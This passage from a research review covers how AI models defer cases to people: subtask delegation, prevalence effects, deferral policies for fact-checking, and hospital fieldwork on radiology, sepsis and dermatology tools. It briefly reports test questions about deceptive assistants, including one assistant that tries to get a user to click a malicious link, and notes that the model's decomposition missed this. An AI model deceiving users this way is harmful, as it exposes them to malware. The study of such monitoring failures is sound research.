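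Low confidence was also an imperfect guide to where people could help. The model was wrong and most participants were right on only 8.9% of the 952 test questions, which included those where the model had high confidence. The best rule for choosing between the model's answer and the participants' answer raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. On the questions about deceptive assistants, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

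### Deferring part of a question

Subtask delegation resembles the clinical experiment because a person sees some of the model's answers and has to supply others. GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them all. It passed about a fifth of the subtasks to a person because its confidence in its answer was below 0.8. It then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

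With this help, most participants' final answers were right on 11 of 20 questions that required several facts from the web, compared with 9 without it. On difficult science questions, the number fell from 6 of 12 to 1. These problems required several pieces of evidence at once, so separate answers were of little use. On reading comprehension, the number rose from 6 of 16 to 10, but people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, so almost all the improvement must have come from the model's own work.

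The design failed on all 17 questions about deceptive assistants. In one conversation about gardening, an assistant tried to persuade a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. It did not include a subtask about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so even a careful person could not correct the result by completing the subtasks she received.

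Xu and colleagues point out that subtask delegation, unlike the two suggested answers, did not help people more when the model was right. They attribute this to participants not seeing the model's answers. But they also describe a screen that displayed the model's answer and confidence for every subtask. In addition, GPT-5-mini, rather than the participants, wrote the final answer from the subtask answers. The comparison therefore cannot show whether hiding a model's answers reduces overreliance. A clearer test would randomly assign people to see the model's answers, a deferral message or neither, and have them all answer the same low-confidence questions in full.

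## Experiments on which cases are left to people

The Serengeti and clinical experiments varied what people read about a deferred case. In daily use, a deferral system also changes which cases people see. If a model clears most of the healthy images, a larger share of the images left to the radiologist will show disease, and she may not know how much larger. Experiments have tested whether the mix of cases affects people's decisions, and one also tested whether a designer can predict how accurate those decisions will be.

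### Why a model defers more of the rarer class

Suppose 3% of patients have a collapsed lung, and a calibrated model defers whenever its predicted probability is near 50%. An image with features that are 30 times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it raises the probability from 3% to 48%. Equally strong evidence against the condition lowers it to 0.1%. The model therefore gives many sick patients a probability near 50% but most healthy patients one near zero, so it defers a larger share of the sick.

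Pesenti and colleagues found this pattern with all three deferral methods they trained on chest X-rays. Deferral made the mix of images with and without collapsed lungs more even, because collapsed lungs were rare among the original images.

Deferral can also make the mix of cases left to people more lopsided if the training data contain few examples of a class that is common when the model is used. Pesenti and colleagues simulated this by removing training examples of one class and then letting the model defer 10% of cases. On photographs of galaxies, that class grew from about half of the deferred set to about 90% with two of the three methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third. On tweets sorted by whether they contained hate speech, it grew from about half to about 90% with all three.

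### The prevalence effect

Psychologists have studied for two decades how people perform when one kind of case is much rarer than another, mostly in tasks where people search an image for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

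People might miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they now want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If *H* is the share of targets that a person reports, and *F* is the share of target-free images on which she gives a false alarm, then

sensitivity *d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and criterion *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

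where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Somebody who reports 90% of the targets and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other images has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. If her sensitivity stays the same but she starts to miss 35% of the targets, her false alarms fall to about 1.5% and her criterion rises to 0.9.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (their criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not clearly change. Professionals did not clearly differ from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the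 data needed to include them.

A stricter criterion is sometimes the right choice. If 5% of images contain a target, a person with a sensitivity of 2.56 makes the fewest errors overall by using a criterion so strict that they miss about 45% of the targets. A stricter criterion does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

Feedback makes the shift larger. When targets are rare, feedback after each image mostly confirms that there was no target, which strengthens people's expectation that the next image won't have one. Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that when disease was rare, people who got feedback became less willing to call a lesion diseased, while those without feedback became slightly more willing, though the latter change could have been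 due to chance. Clearer reversals have appeared in tasks where people sort items that differ by degrees. As one category becomes rarer, people start to include items they would previously have left out, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* examined both effects in experts and novices who were telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones.

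If the prevalence effect holds for radiologists, deferral could help them by removing healthy images, making disease less rare among the images they read. A retrospective simulation would miss this benefit because it reuses old labels. A hospital could also try a remedy that Wolfe and colleagues tested, in which people occasionally work through a short batch with many targets and get feedback on it. Participants then reported targets more readily in the batches that followed, where targets were rare.

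### A lopsided set of galaxies

Pesenti and colleagues tested how people respond when a model leaves them mostly one kind of case. They told 226 online participants that a model had chosen to leave 150 photographs of galaxies to a human. Participants sorted the galaxies into "smooth" ones, which fade gradually from the centre, and "non-smooth" ones, which have visible features such as spiral arms. One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. The researchers did not tell participants the mix or give them feedback.

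| Deferred set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth, half non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the averages that Pesenti and colleagues report.)

People did worst on whichever kind of galaxy dominated their set. The odds of a correct answer on a smooth galaxy were 2.2 times as high in the evenly split set as in the mostly smooth one, and the odds on a non-smooth galaxy were 1.9 times as high in the evenly split set as in the mostly non-smooth one. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people make more errors on the rare kind.

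The fixed-human assumption would have overestimated people's accuracy here. If people had been as accurate on each kind of galaxy as they were in the even set, they would have judged about 73% of the mostly smooth set and about 77% of the mostly non-smooth set correctly. Their actual accuracy was 8 percentage points lower on the mostly smooth set and 11 points lower on the mostly non-smooth set.

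They could still tell the two kinds apart fairly well. The averages in the table imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the even set and the mostly smooth set, and 1.2 in the mostly non-smooth set. Their readiness to give each answer changed more. People who saw 90% smooth galaxies called only about 57% of them smooth, but would have called 67% smooth if they had judged as people did in the even set. Somebody who knew the mix could have scored 90% by answering "smooth" every time. Always giving the more common answer would be useless in a hospital, but that score shows how much information people lacked.

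### Expectations about the mix

Pesenti and colleagues tentatively attribute the errors to the test-taker's effect, a tendency psychologists have observed in multiple-choice exams. Students expect the correct answers to be scattered across the options. After several answers of "B" in a row, they doubt themselves and may change a correct answer to make the pattern look more random.

To look for this, Pesenti and colleagues examined the images on which participants gave a different answer than they had for the previous image. In both lopsided sets, these switches were less likely to be correct after a longer run of identical answers. Each additional answer in the run lowered the odds of a correct switch by about 8% in the mostly smooth set and 5% in the mostly non-smooth set. The even set showed no such decline.

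This is weak evidence for the test-taker's effect, because the same decline could occur if people judged every galaxy independently. In the mostly smooth set, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends it is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. A short run more often consists of "non-smooth" answers, and the switch to "smooth" that ends such a run is usually right. If everyone in that group had the average accuracies in the table and ignored previous answers, their switches would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. A better test would compare only switches in the same direction.

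The lack of feedback suggests another explanation. Participants may have widened the rare category, as people do in experiments on prevalence-induced concept change. Either way, the galaxy result need not conflict with the prevalence effect, because participants sorted objects instead of searching for them, and nobody told them how often each answer was right. Their accuracy did not change clearly over the 150 images, so whatever shifted their judgment probably did so early.

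An experiment could tell some participants the true mix of galaxies and give others feedback. If false expectations cause the errors, stating the mix should reduce them. The experiment also needs a group that sees the same galaxies without hearing about a model. All participants in the original study believed that a model had deferred the images. Its results therefore show the effect of the mix, but not whether deferral contributed.

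The experiment's results may not apply to hospitals. Radiologists often get feedback late or not at all, as in the galaxy task, but they know far more about how common a disease is. That knowledge may be out of date once a hospital introduces a deferral system.

### When people receive the cases a model passes on

According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people performed better and were more satisfied when a model delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. Pesenti and colleagues add that people who worked on cases the model had actually deferred were more confident in their ability to do the task (higher self-efficacy) than people who worked on a random selection of cases.

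A method that learns where people are accurate will send them cases that suit them, so they can score higher than on a random selection even if a deferral doesn't help them decide any particular case better. Satisfaction also matters, because a worker who feels useful may be more willing to keep using the system. But if her confidence is based on a selected set of cases, it could mislead her about her ability on the rest.

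### Predicting accuracy from the score people see

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose a way to predict how accurate people will be under a deferral policy before anyone tries it. They apply the method to fact-checking. Let *x* be a calibrated score for the probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing *x*. A designer can estimate *V* by showing people scores and recording how often they are right at each one.

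Without a person, the model would call the statement true if *x* is above one half and false otherwise. Its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, written max(*x*, 1 − *x*). A designer who wants as many correct answers as possible should therefore automate the case when

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

If people are right 79% of the time after seeing a score of 0.81, the model should decide those statements, because it is right about 81% of the time. At a score of 0.5, the model is right only about half the time, so people should decide if they are right 62% of the time. An ideal worker would never be less accurate than the model, since she could always follow its score, so automation helps only because real people sometimes combine the evidence badly.

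The shape of *V* determines what people should see on the cases they decide. Suppose 28 of 100 statements have a score of 0.24 and the other 72 have a score of 0.81, for an average of 0.65. People in the experiment were right about 73% of the time when shown 0.24, 79% when shown 0.81 and 67% when shown 0.65. They should therefore get about 77 statements right if the system shows each statement's own score, but only about 67 if it shows the average for every statement. When *V* is convex, meaning that its average over several points is never below its value at their average, showing the individual scores is always at least as good as averaging them.

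If confident scores made people stop checking, *V* would not be convex. People might then be more accurate with less precise information, and a designer should hide part of the score.

The method assumes that a message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys. A message of "57%" must therefore have the same effect on accuracy whether 57% is the model's score for this statement or the share of true statements in a large deferred set. Unlike the fixed-human assumption, this assumption allows people to adjust to the mix of deferred cases if they know what it is.

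Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a policy that automates only statements with a score above 0.58 and passes the rest to people without showing the scores. Under the fixed-human assumption, the answers people gave on the ordinary mix of statements imply 61.2% accuracy on the deferred ones. Their method predicts 65.3%, because people would know that the deferred statements are less likely to be true than usual. They did not test this policy with participants.

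### Testing five policies

The researchers tested five other policies in a large online experiment. Participants judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers and learned the correct answer after each statement. The scores came from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, used without internet access, and the researchers calibrated them.

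In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the score. The *V* estimated from their answers was approximately convex. People were less accurate than the model at scores below 0.33 or above 0.69, and more accurate in between. The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of the five policies, then had 2,000 new people judge eight statements under each policy.

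| Statements the model decides | What people see on the others | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.33 or above 0.69 | Each statement's score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Scores below about 0.40 or above 0.68 | Only the share that is true, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| None | Each statement's score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| None | One of three averages: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
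| None | Only the share that is true, 65% | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(Accuracy covers all statements, including those that the model decides.)

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy, even though four of the five policies were new to the method. The largest error was for the policy in which people decided everything without individual scores. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the model are also somewhat easier for people. The method assumes that a message of 65% has the same effect on a mixed pile as on statements that all score 0.65, but the mixed pile contains more easy statements. When the researchers re-estimated *V* from the second stage, the error for this policy grew to 2.0 points.

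The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the model alone and 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide every case with the scores. A statistical formula that combined people's answers with the scores reached 75.3%, so deferral achieved nearly all the accuracy available from combining the two.

Under the policy without individual scores, deferral made little difference to how well people decided, which is consistent with the fixed-human assumption. When people had no scores and no statements were automated, they were right on about 64% of the statements in the band that this policy defers. When the model decided the statements outside that band, people's accuracy on the deferred statements was again close to 64%.

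The galaxy study suggests the opposite, but its mix of cases was far more extreme, and participants had to guess it. In the fact-checking experiment, the model removed statements from both ends of the scale, so the share of true statements fell only from 65% to 57%, and the screen showed the new share. The comparison also leaves out some effects of a real system, because people in both conditions knew that they were working with AI fact-checkers, and nobody used a policy for more than eight statements before moving to the next.

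### Loss of effort and overconfidence

People checked less when they saw the model's score for each statement. When they knew only the overall share of true statements, they spent about 48 seconds on each statement and reported using outside sources for 69% of them. With the individual scores, these figures fell to about 45 seconds and 63%.

Seeing the model's score reduced the time people spent mainly when the model was confident. The reduction was 7 seconds when the score was above 0.75 and 4 seconds when it was below 0.25. Between those values, it was about 1 second, which could be chance. Under the best policy, the model decides the confident cases itself, so much of the reduction would have been on statements that people no longer see.

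Checking less only slightly reduced the quality of people's own evidence. The drop was clearest for scores below 0.25, where judgments based on that evidence alone would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often. The drop may be larger in other workplaces. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. If effort falls that sharply, *V* may not be convex, and showing people the exact score could be worse than showing them something vaguer.

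Overconfidence in their own evidence hurt participants' performance more than loss of effort did. Of the statements people called certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false. The researchers fitted the same kind of weighted odds formula as in the chest X-ray experiment, which two of them had also worked on. The fitted weights were 1.6 for people's own evidence and 0.8 for the model's, whereas an ideal worker would give both a weight of 1.

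With these weights, a person whose own evidence favours "true" by 2 to 1 treats it as about 3 to 1. If the model's evidence favours "false" by 4 to 1, she also treats that as about 3 to 1. She therefore calls the statement a toss-up, when the correct odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "false".

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing people's slight neglect of the model would add only 0.1. Telling these participants that the model is reliable would help little, since they already gave its score roughly the right weight. They needed to learn how often they were wrong themselves, and immediate feedback on 30 or 40 statements was not enough to teach them. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

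The radiologists had done the opposite, giving their own evidence nearly the right weight and the model's far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The experiments also differed in task and in how the researchers estimated people's own evidence, so comparing them can't establish that explanation.

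### Whether to show the prediction on a deferred case

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that people should see the model's score on deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues recommended telling people that the model had deferred but hiding its prediction. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the displays differed. Bondi and colleagues' participants saw only a label, on wildlife pictures chosen so that the labels carried no information. A calibrated score for those pictures would have been 50%, from which people could have seen that the model had nothing to add. They could not see this from the label alone. The argument from convexity applies only to messages that give the correct probability.

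Even when the scores were calibrated, showing them on deferred statements raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The gain was small because all the deferred scores were fairly close to 50%, where *V* is nearly flat. When people had to decide every statement, the scores covered the whole range, and showing them raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

Showing people the model's score is more useful when the system defers a wide range of cases. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a hospital may defer images with scores from below 1% up to 95%. A radiologist would then benefit from knowing whether an image scored 2% or 90%. If the hospital defers only images with scores near 50%, it loses little by hiding the scores, and it avoids the risk of showing radiologists scores that are badly calibrated on those images. To find out whether showing the score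 helps on a given task, researchers could have people judge the same deferred cases with no prediction, only the predicted label, or a calibrated score.

A designer could also exaggerate the scores to make up for people's tendency to respond too weakly to them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, with no automation, accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated scores at face value. Once people learned what the scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration had removed information.

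### What happens when the model improves

*V* describes how people respond to a score, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with scores from a newer model without recruiting anyone. They scored 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI.

| | GPT-4o, no web access | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the scores | 74.1% | 83.0% |
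| Model defers when people should do better | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements deferred | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who saw the scores and decided every case would have been slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but they would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol because they would overrule too many of its correct predictions. Deferral avoids that loss, but with Sol the gain from involving people shrinks to less than half a point.

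These figures were calculated on the assumption that people respond to a score from Sol as they did to the same score from GPT-4o. That may be too optimistic for the deferred statements. GPT-4o could not search the web, so some of the statements on which it had low confidence were easy for a person who could. The statements on which Sol still has low confidence after a search may be obscure or ambiguous, and people would probably do worse on them than *V* predicts. Some may not have a clear answer. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol's answer differed from the database's label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous for 12.

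## Fieldwork in hospitals: how professionals judge an opaque model

Fieldworkers study how clinicians rely on a model by watching them at work or interviewing them about their work. A radiologist at work has a queue of patients, colleagues she can ask and responsibility for the diagnosis, and she can ignore the model if she likes. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers decide which cases clinicians see, how long they have and what they know about the model.

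### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes fieldwork with 40 radiologists in the chest, breast and children's imaging departments of a large American teaching hospital, which it calls Urbanside. The fieldwork began in January 2019 and included over 500 hours of observation across ten months. The researchers documented more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews, 12 formal and 21 during work or short breaks. Because the radiologists were also teaching, they often explained their reasoning aloud, including doubts that would not appear in a patient's report.

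Each of the three departments had an AI tool for one task. All the tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. The radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the tool's, as participants do in many laboratory experiments.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find small growths (nodules) and judge whether they could be cancer | Find abnormal areas and judge whether they could be cancer | Judge how mature a child's skeleton is |
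| Main evidence | CT scan, a stack of thin cross-sections | Eight mammogram images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook |
| Tool's output | Circles on the scan | Shapes on the mammogram | An age in years and months, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Checked the result and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the result and dismissed it | Looked again and kept the first answer |

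### Why disagreement raised uncertainty

In all three departments, the radiologist's judgment differed from the tool's output in most of the observed cases. The chest and breast tools sometimes failed to mark an area that worried the radiologist, but more often they marked areas she had not picked out.

Radiologists were relieved when the tool agreed with them. One chest radiologist felt very comfortable reporting a scan as clear when neither she nor the tool had found a nodule. She may have been more confident than the evidence justified, because she and the tool read the same scan. If two ribs hide a nodule from her, they may also hide it from the tool.

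When a radiologist and the tool disagreed, the radiologist had no way to ask about the tool's answer. A breast radiologist could not see why the tool had marked some calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) but not others that looked identical to her. The children's radiologists usually gave bone age in whole years, so they did not know what to make of a result such as 11 years and 8 months, which was more precise than any distinction they could see on the X-ray. One of them began to wonder whether she was bad at reading bone ages.

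It is reasonable for a radiologist to lose some confidence when an accurate tool disagrees with her, but if the tool is opaque, she can't easily tell how much less confident to be in a particular case.

### AI interrogation practices

Only the chest radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to "AI interrogation practices", the things experts do to relate a tool's claim to their own knowledge. When the tool marked an unexpected spot, a chest radiologist would typically:

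- enlarge that part of the scan;
- scroll through the neighbouring cross-sections, since a blood vessel continues from one to the next while a nodule ends abruptly;
- change the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density;
- look for the same spot on the patient's earlier scans, since a nodule that has not grown in years is probably harmless;
- accept the result, overrule it or combine it with her own view.

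One radiologist saw three marks he had not expected. He checked them, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another recognised two marks as normal parts of the bones and was more confident in his diagnosis after ruling them out.

Through these steps, the radiologists used the scan to check whether the tool's claim was true, but they did not learn how the tool reached its result. The highlighted path in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly helped people by making an answer easier to check.

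The chest radiologists came to count on the tool. When its results failed to load for one scan, a radiologist contacted the technician and worked on another case while she waited. When she learned that the fault was technical, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. A deferral system would also leave her without a prediction she was used to having. The incident suggests that taking away a familiar prediction may not return people to the way they worked before. But a single incident cannot show whether she read the scan better or worse than she would have before the hospital had the tool, and a technical fault does not hint that a case is difficult, as a deferral might.

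### What the other departments did

Breast radiologists evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. If the tool marked an area they had already judged normal, they glanced at it and usually dismissed the mark as a false alarm. They also did not cancel a biopsy because the tool had failed to mark an area that worried them. The tool therefore rarely changed their decisions, although some found it useful for spotting small calcifications in dense breast tissue.

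A hospital may own a tool without its radiologists finding it useful. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, many American breast-imaging centres bought such tools after the government required insurers in 2003 to pay for their use.

The children's radiologists had looked forward to their tool, because they thought of assessing bone age as a matching task that would suit a computer. But when its result differed from theirs, the tool gave them nothing new to examine. One radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She compared the X-ray with the textbook again and kept her answer.

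Two radiologists wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, because they would have disagreed with that approach. Software can help explain a result by mapping the parts of the X-ray that most influenced it. Such a map might have answered their question, but the hospital had not installed this feature.

Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' approach "engaged augmentation" and the other two departments' approach "unengaged augmentation", in which people accept or ignore a tool's results without much thought. They argue that unengaged augmentation is close to automation. That is true when people accept results blindly, but a radiologist who ignores every result spends time opening the tool and then makes the decision herself, much as she would without it.

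### Why only one department checked the tool

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other material they could examine. High stakes alone don't explain the difference, since missing a breast cancer is as serious as missing a lung cancer. Attitudes to AI were similar in all three departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

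The chest radiologists worried a great deal about overlooking a nodule, and a circle around a spot they missed helps with that. The breast radiologists had more trouble deciding whether an abnormal area was malignant than finding it, and a mark without reasons may not help much with that decision. The chest radiologists were also under time pressure, but they could examine a marked spot from many angles, whereas a single X-ray of a hand showed little more to examine.

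Three departments are too few to separate these explanations from each other or from differences between the tools. The chest tool may have been more useful. The researchers did not measure how often each tool's marks were right, so they could not tell whether the breast radiologists relied too little on a good tool or were right to ignore a poor one.

Time pressure could make it impractical to check even a useful tool's marks. Suppose one in 200 unexpected marks shows a cancer that the radiologist missed, and checking a mark takes 30 seconds. Finding one more cancer then takes 100 minutes of checking. A hospital might consider that worthwhile, but a radiologist with 100 patients to evaluate that day may not have the time. An experiment that gives participants as long as they need would not reveal this problem. A hospital could test the explanation by randomly giving some breast radiologists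 fewer patients and observing whether they check more of the marks.

### Why colleagues are easier to rely on

Radiologists also take advice from people who cannot fully explain their reasoning. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper from the same hospital, describes a breast radiologist who felt more confident in a diagnosis after consulting a colleague. She had chosen the colleague for her reputation, and mentioned that she called back only 6% of women for further tests, far fewer than the department's average. A low recall rate is incomplete evidence of skill, because a radiologist who calls back few women could also be missing cancers. But the radiologist had also worked with this colleague and knew her strengths.

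Radiologists can choose when to ask a colleague, usually when they are in doubt. The tools gave a result for every patient, so they created doubt and extra work on cases the radiologist had found simple. Experiments in which participants work alone with a model do not show how the model compares with the advice they would otherwise seek.

### Why a high reported accuracy did not settle the matter

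Professionals might judge a tool by its published accuracy, as they would judge a colleague by reputation. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed 23 managers at Urbanside, most of them also practising radiologists, as they decided whether to adopt five AI tools, including one for bone age. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings over 11 months and conducted 22 interviews.

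The managers began with each tool's reported performance, usually its AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The bone-age tool had a reported AUC of 0.989. A mammogram tool's was 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than that of the radiologists it was compared with.

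Yet all five tools disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own patients. A tool for outlining brain tumours included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. As the managers looked for explanations, they began to question the "ground truth", the labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model.

Some of the problems came from how the developers set up the task. In the study of the mammogram tool, radiologists did not see patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the AI. Radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore those images, so the study did not show how the tool compared with radiologists working normally. A breast ultrasound tool used only two cropped images and left out clinical information that the managers considered important.

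A deeper problem was that experts disagree, and often no better standard exists to settle who is right. Suppose two radiologists each label 90% of images correctly, with two possible labels and independent errors. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. A tool that exactly copies the first radiologist scores 100% against her labels but 82% against the second radiologist's. A tool that is always right scores 90% against either. Anyone who used the first radiologist's labels as the ground truth would therefore rate the copy above the tool that is always right.

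The hospital's own tests had the same weakness. The managers compared the bone-age tool with the average judgment of two senior radiologists, and one manager admitted she did not know how good the hospital's experts were at the task. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsy results, while the hospital relied on one radiologist's judgment for most cases. A poor result could therefore mean the tool was wrong, the radiologist was wrong, or they followed different conventions. Engineers who train a deferral rule on such labels would misjudge the error rates of both the model and the person.

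Lebovitz and colleagues argue that labels capture experts' conclusions ("know-what") but leave out how the experts reach them ("know-how"). For a radiologist, know-how includes comparing earlier images, weighing a patient's history and ordering another test when she is unsure. A tool can match her past conclusions without being able to do these things.

The managers still went ahead with three of the five tools, after considering how serious an error would be and how good the existing method was. One tool moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists would still read every X-ray, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms as long as the tool did not miss urgent patients. They also kept the bone-age and brain-tumour tools, partly because the existing methods were unreliable. The future of the two breast tools remained unclear.

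### Sepsis alerts that clinicians could check at the bedside

The radiologists at Urbanside struggled with results they could not explain, but clinicians at another hospital accepted a system few of them understood. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for at least six months. TREWS monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs. When it issues an alert, a clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives.

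None of the clinicians fully understood the model. Some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had passed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The screen starred the measurements that had most influenced an alert, but clinicians had little time to explore such features. They said knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert would not change their decisions.

Their trust came instead from seeing how TREWS behaved with different kinds of patients, from recommendations by colleagues or department heads, and from being able to question the team that introduced the system and ask for changes. Some also wanted to know whether the patients in the validation studies resembled their own.

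One of these changes made the alerts easier to check. At the clinicians' request, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before issuing an alert, so a doctor could go to the bedside and look for symptoms. Like the chest radiologists, she could check the alert without knowing how the model had produced it. But waiting for symptoms gives clinicians less warning. They said they might act earlier if they saw evidence from a clinical trial, or if patients whose alerts they had dismissed later turned out to have sepsis.

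Henry and colleagues also cite a two-year study of TREWS at five hospitals. The system issued 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour. In most other systems, clinicians respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. The 89% shows that clinicians paid attention to the alerts, but they did not necessarily follow them, because an evaluation can be a dismissal. Clinicians confirmed sepsis for only 38% of the evaluated alerts, or about 34 of every 100 alerts issued. These figures do not show how many of the remaining alerts were right, or how many of the confirmed patients the clinicians would have treated anyway.

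The system also missed about 18% of patients with sepsis. Clinicians described it as a "second pair of eyes" that reduced the mental load of monitoring patients, and emergency staff used the alerts to decide whom to see first. Patients without an alert might therefore get less attention, just as a withheld prediction may have reassured clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. The interviews could not show whether this happened with TREWS.

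Physicians also said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them. Interviews are weak evidence on this point, because people do not always notice what influences them. All the participants came from one hospital, and some of the researchers had helped develop the system, which may have made clinicians less willing to criticise it.

### Dermatologists on responsibility and explanation

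Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, asked 17 dermatologists how they would want to use AI to diagnose melanoma. None had used it on patients, so their answers are expectations. The interviewer was the operational director of the clinic where eleven of them worked. Göndöcs and Dörfler think this encouraged honesty, but some participants may have been more guarded with a manager.

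All 17 participants in Göndöcs and Dörfler's study said that a physician must make the final decision and take responsibility for it. Only one thought an AI might be able to take responsibility someday. The participants worried about their patients and their professional integrity, not about losing their jobs.

Responsibility can make people follow one kind of prediction more readily than another. One dermatologist would remove a mole if the AI classified it as melanoma, even if she thought it was harmless. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if an AI classified a seemingly harmless spot as malignant. When the AI classified a suspicious spot as benign, 73% said this would not make them less likely to take one. The breast radiologists at Urbanside were also unwilling to cancel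 a biopsy just because the tool had found nothing.

Suppose a dermatologist and a model each miss 20% of melanomas and raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless moles, and their errors are independent. If she removes every mole that either of them classifies as melanoma, she misses only 4% of melanomas but removes 19% of the harmless moles. When they disagree, she follows the model only if it classifies the mole as melanoma, and a single figure for how often she follows it would not show this. Experiments in which nobody can be harmed or blamed may also underestimate this pattern.

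The dermatologists wanted scientific evidence that the AI worked, and information about who had designed it and whether it learned from confirmed diagnoses. This is close to the "institutional explanation" that Theunissen and Browning recommend, and to what the clinicians using TREWS found helpful. The dermatologists did not insist on an explanation for every prediction, and many realised that one might not be possible.

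The radiologists at Urbanside, by contrast, wanted to know why a tool had produced a particular result. They had to settle disagreements about individual patients, while the dermatologists had only imagined doing so. The dermatologists might ask for different explanations after using such a system. The children's radiologists had also been enthusiastic about their tool before they had to work with its results.

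### Whether decisions improved

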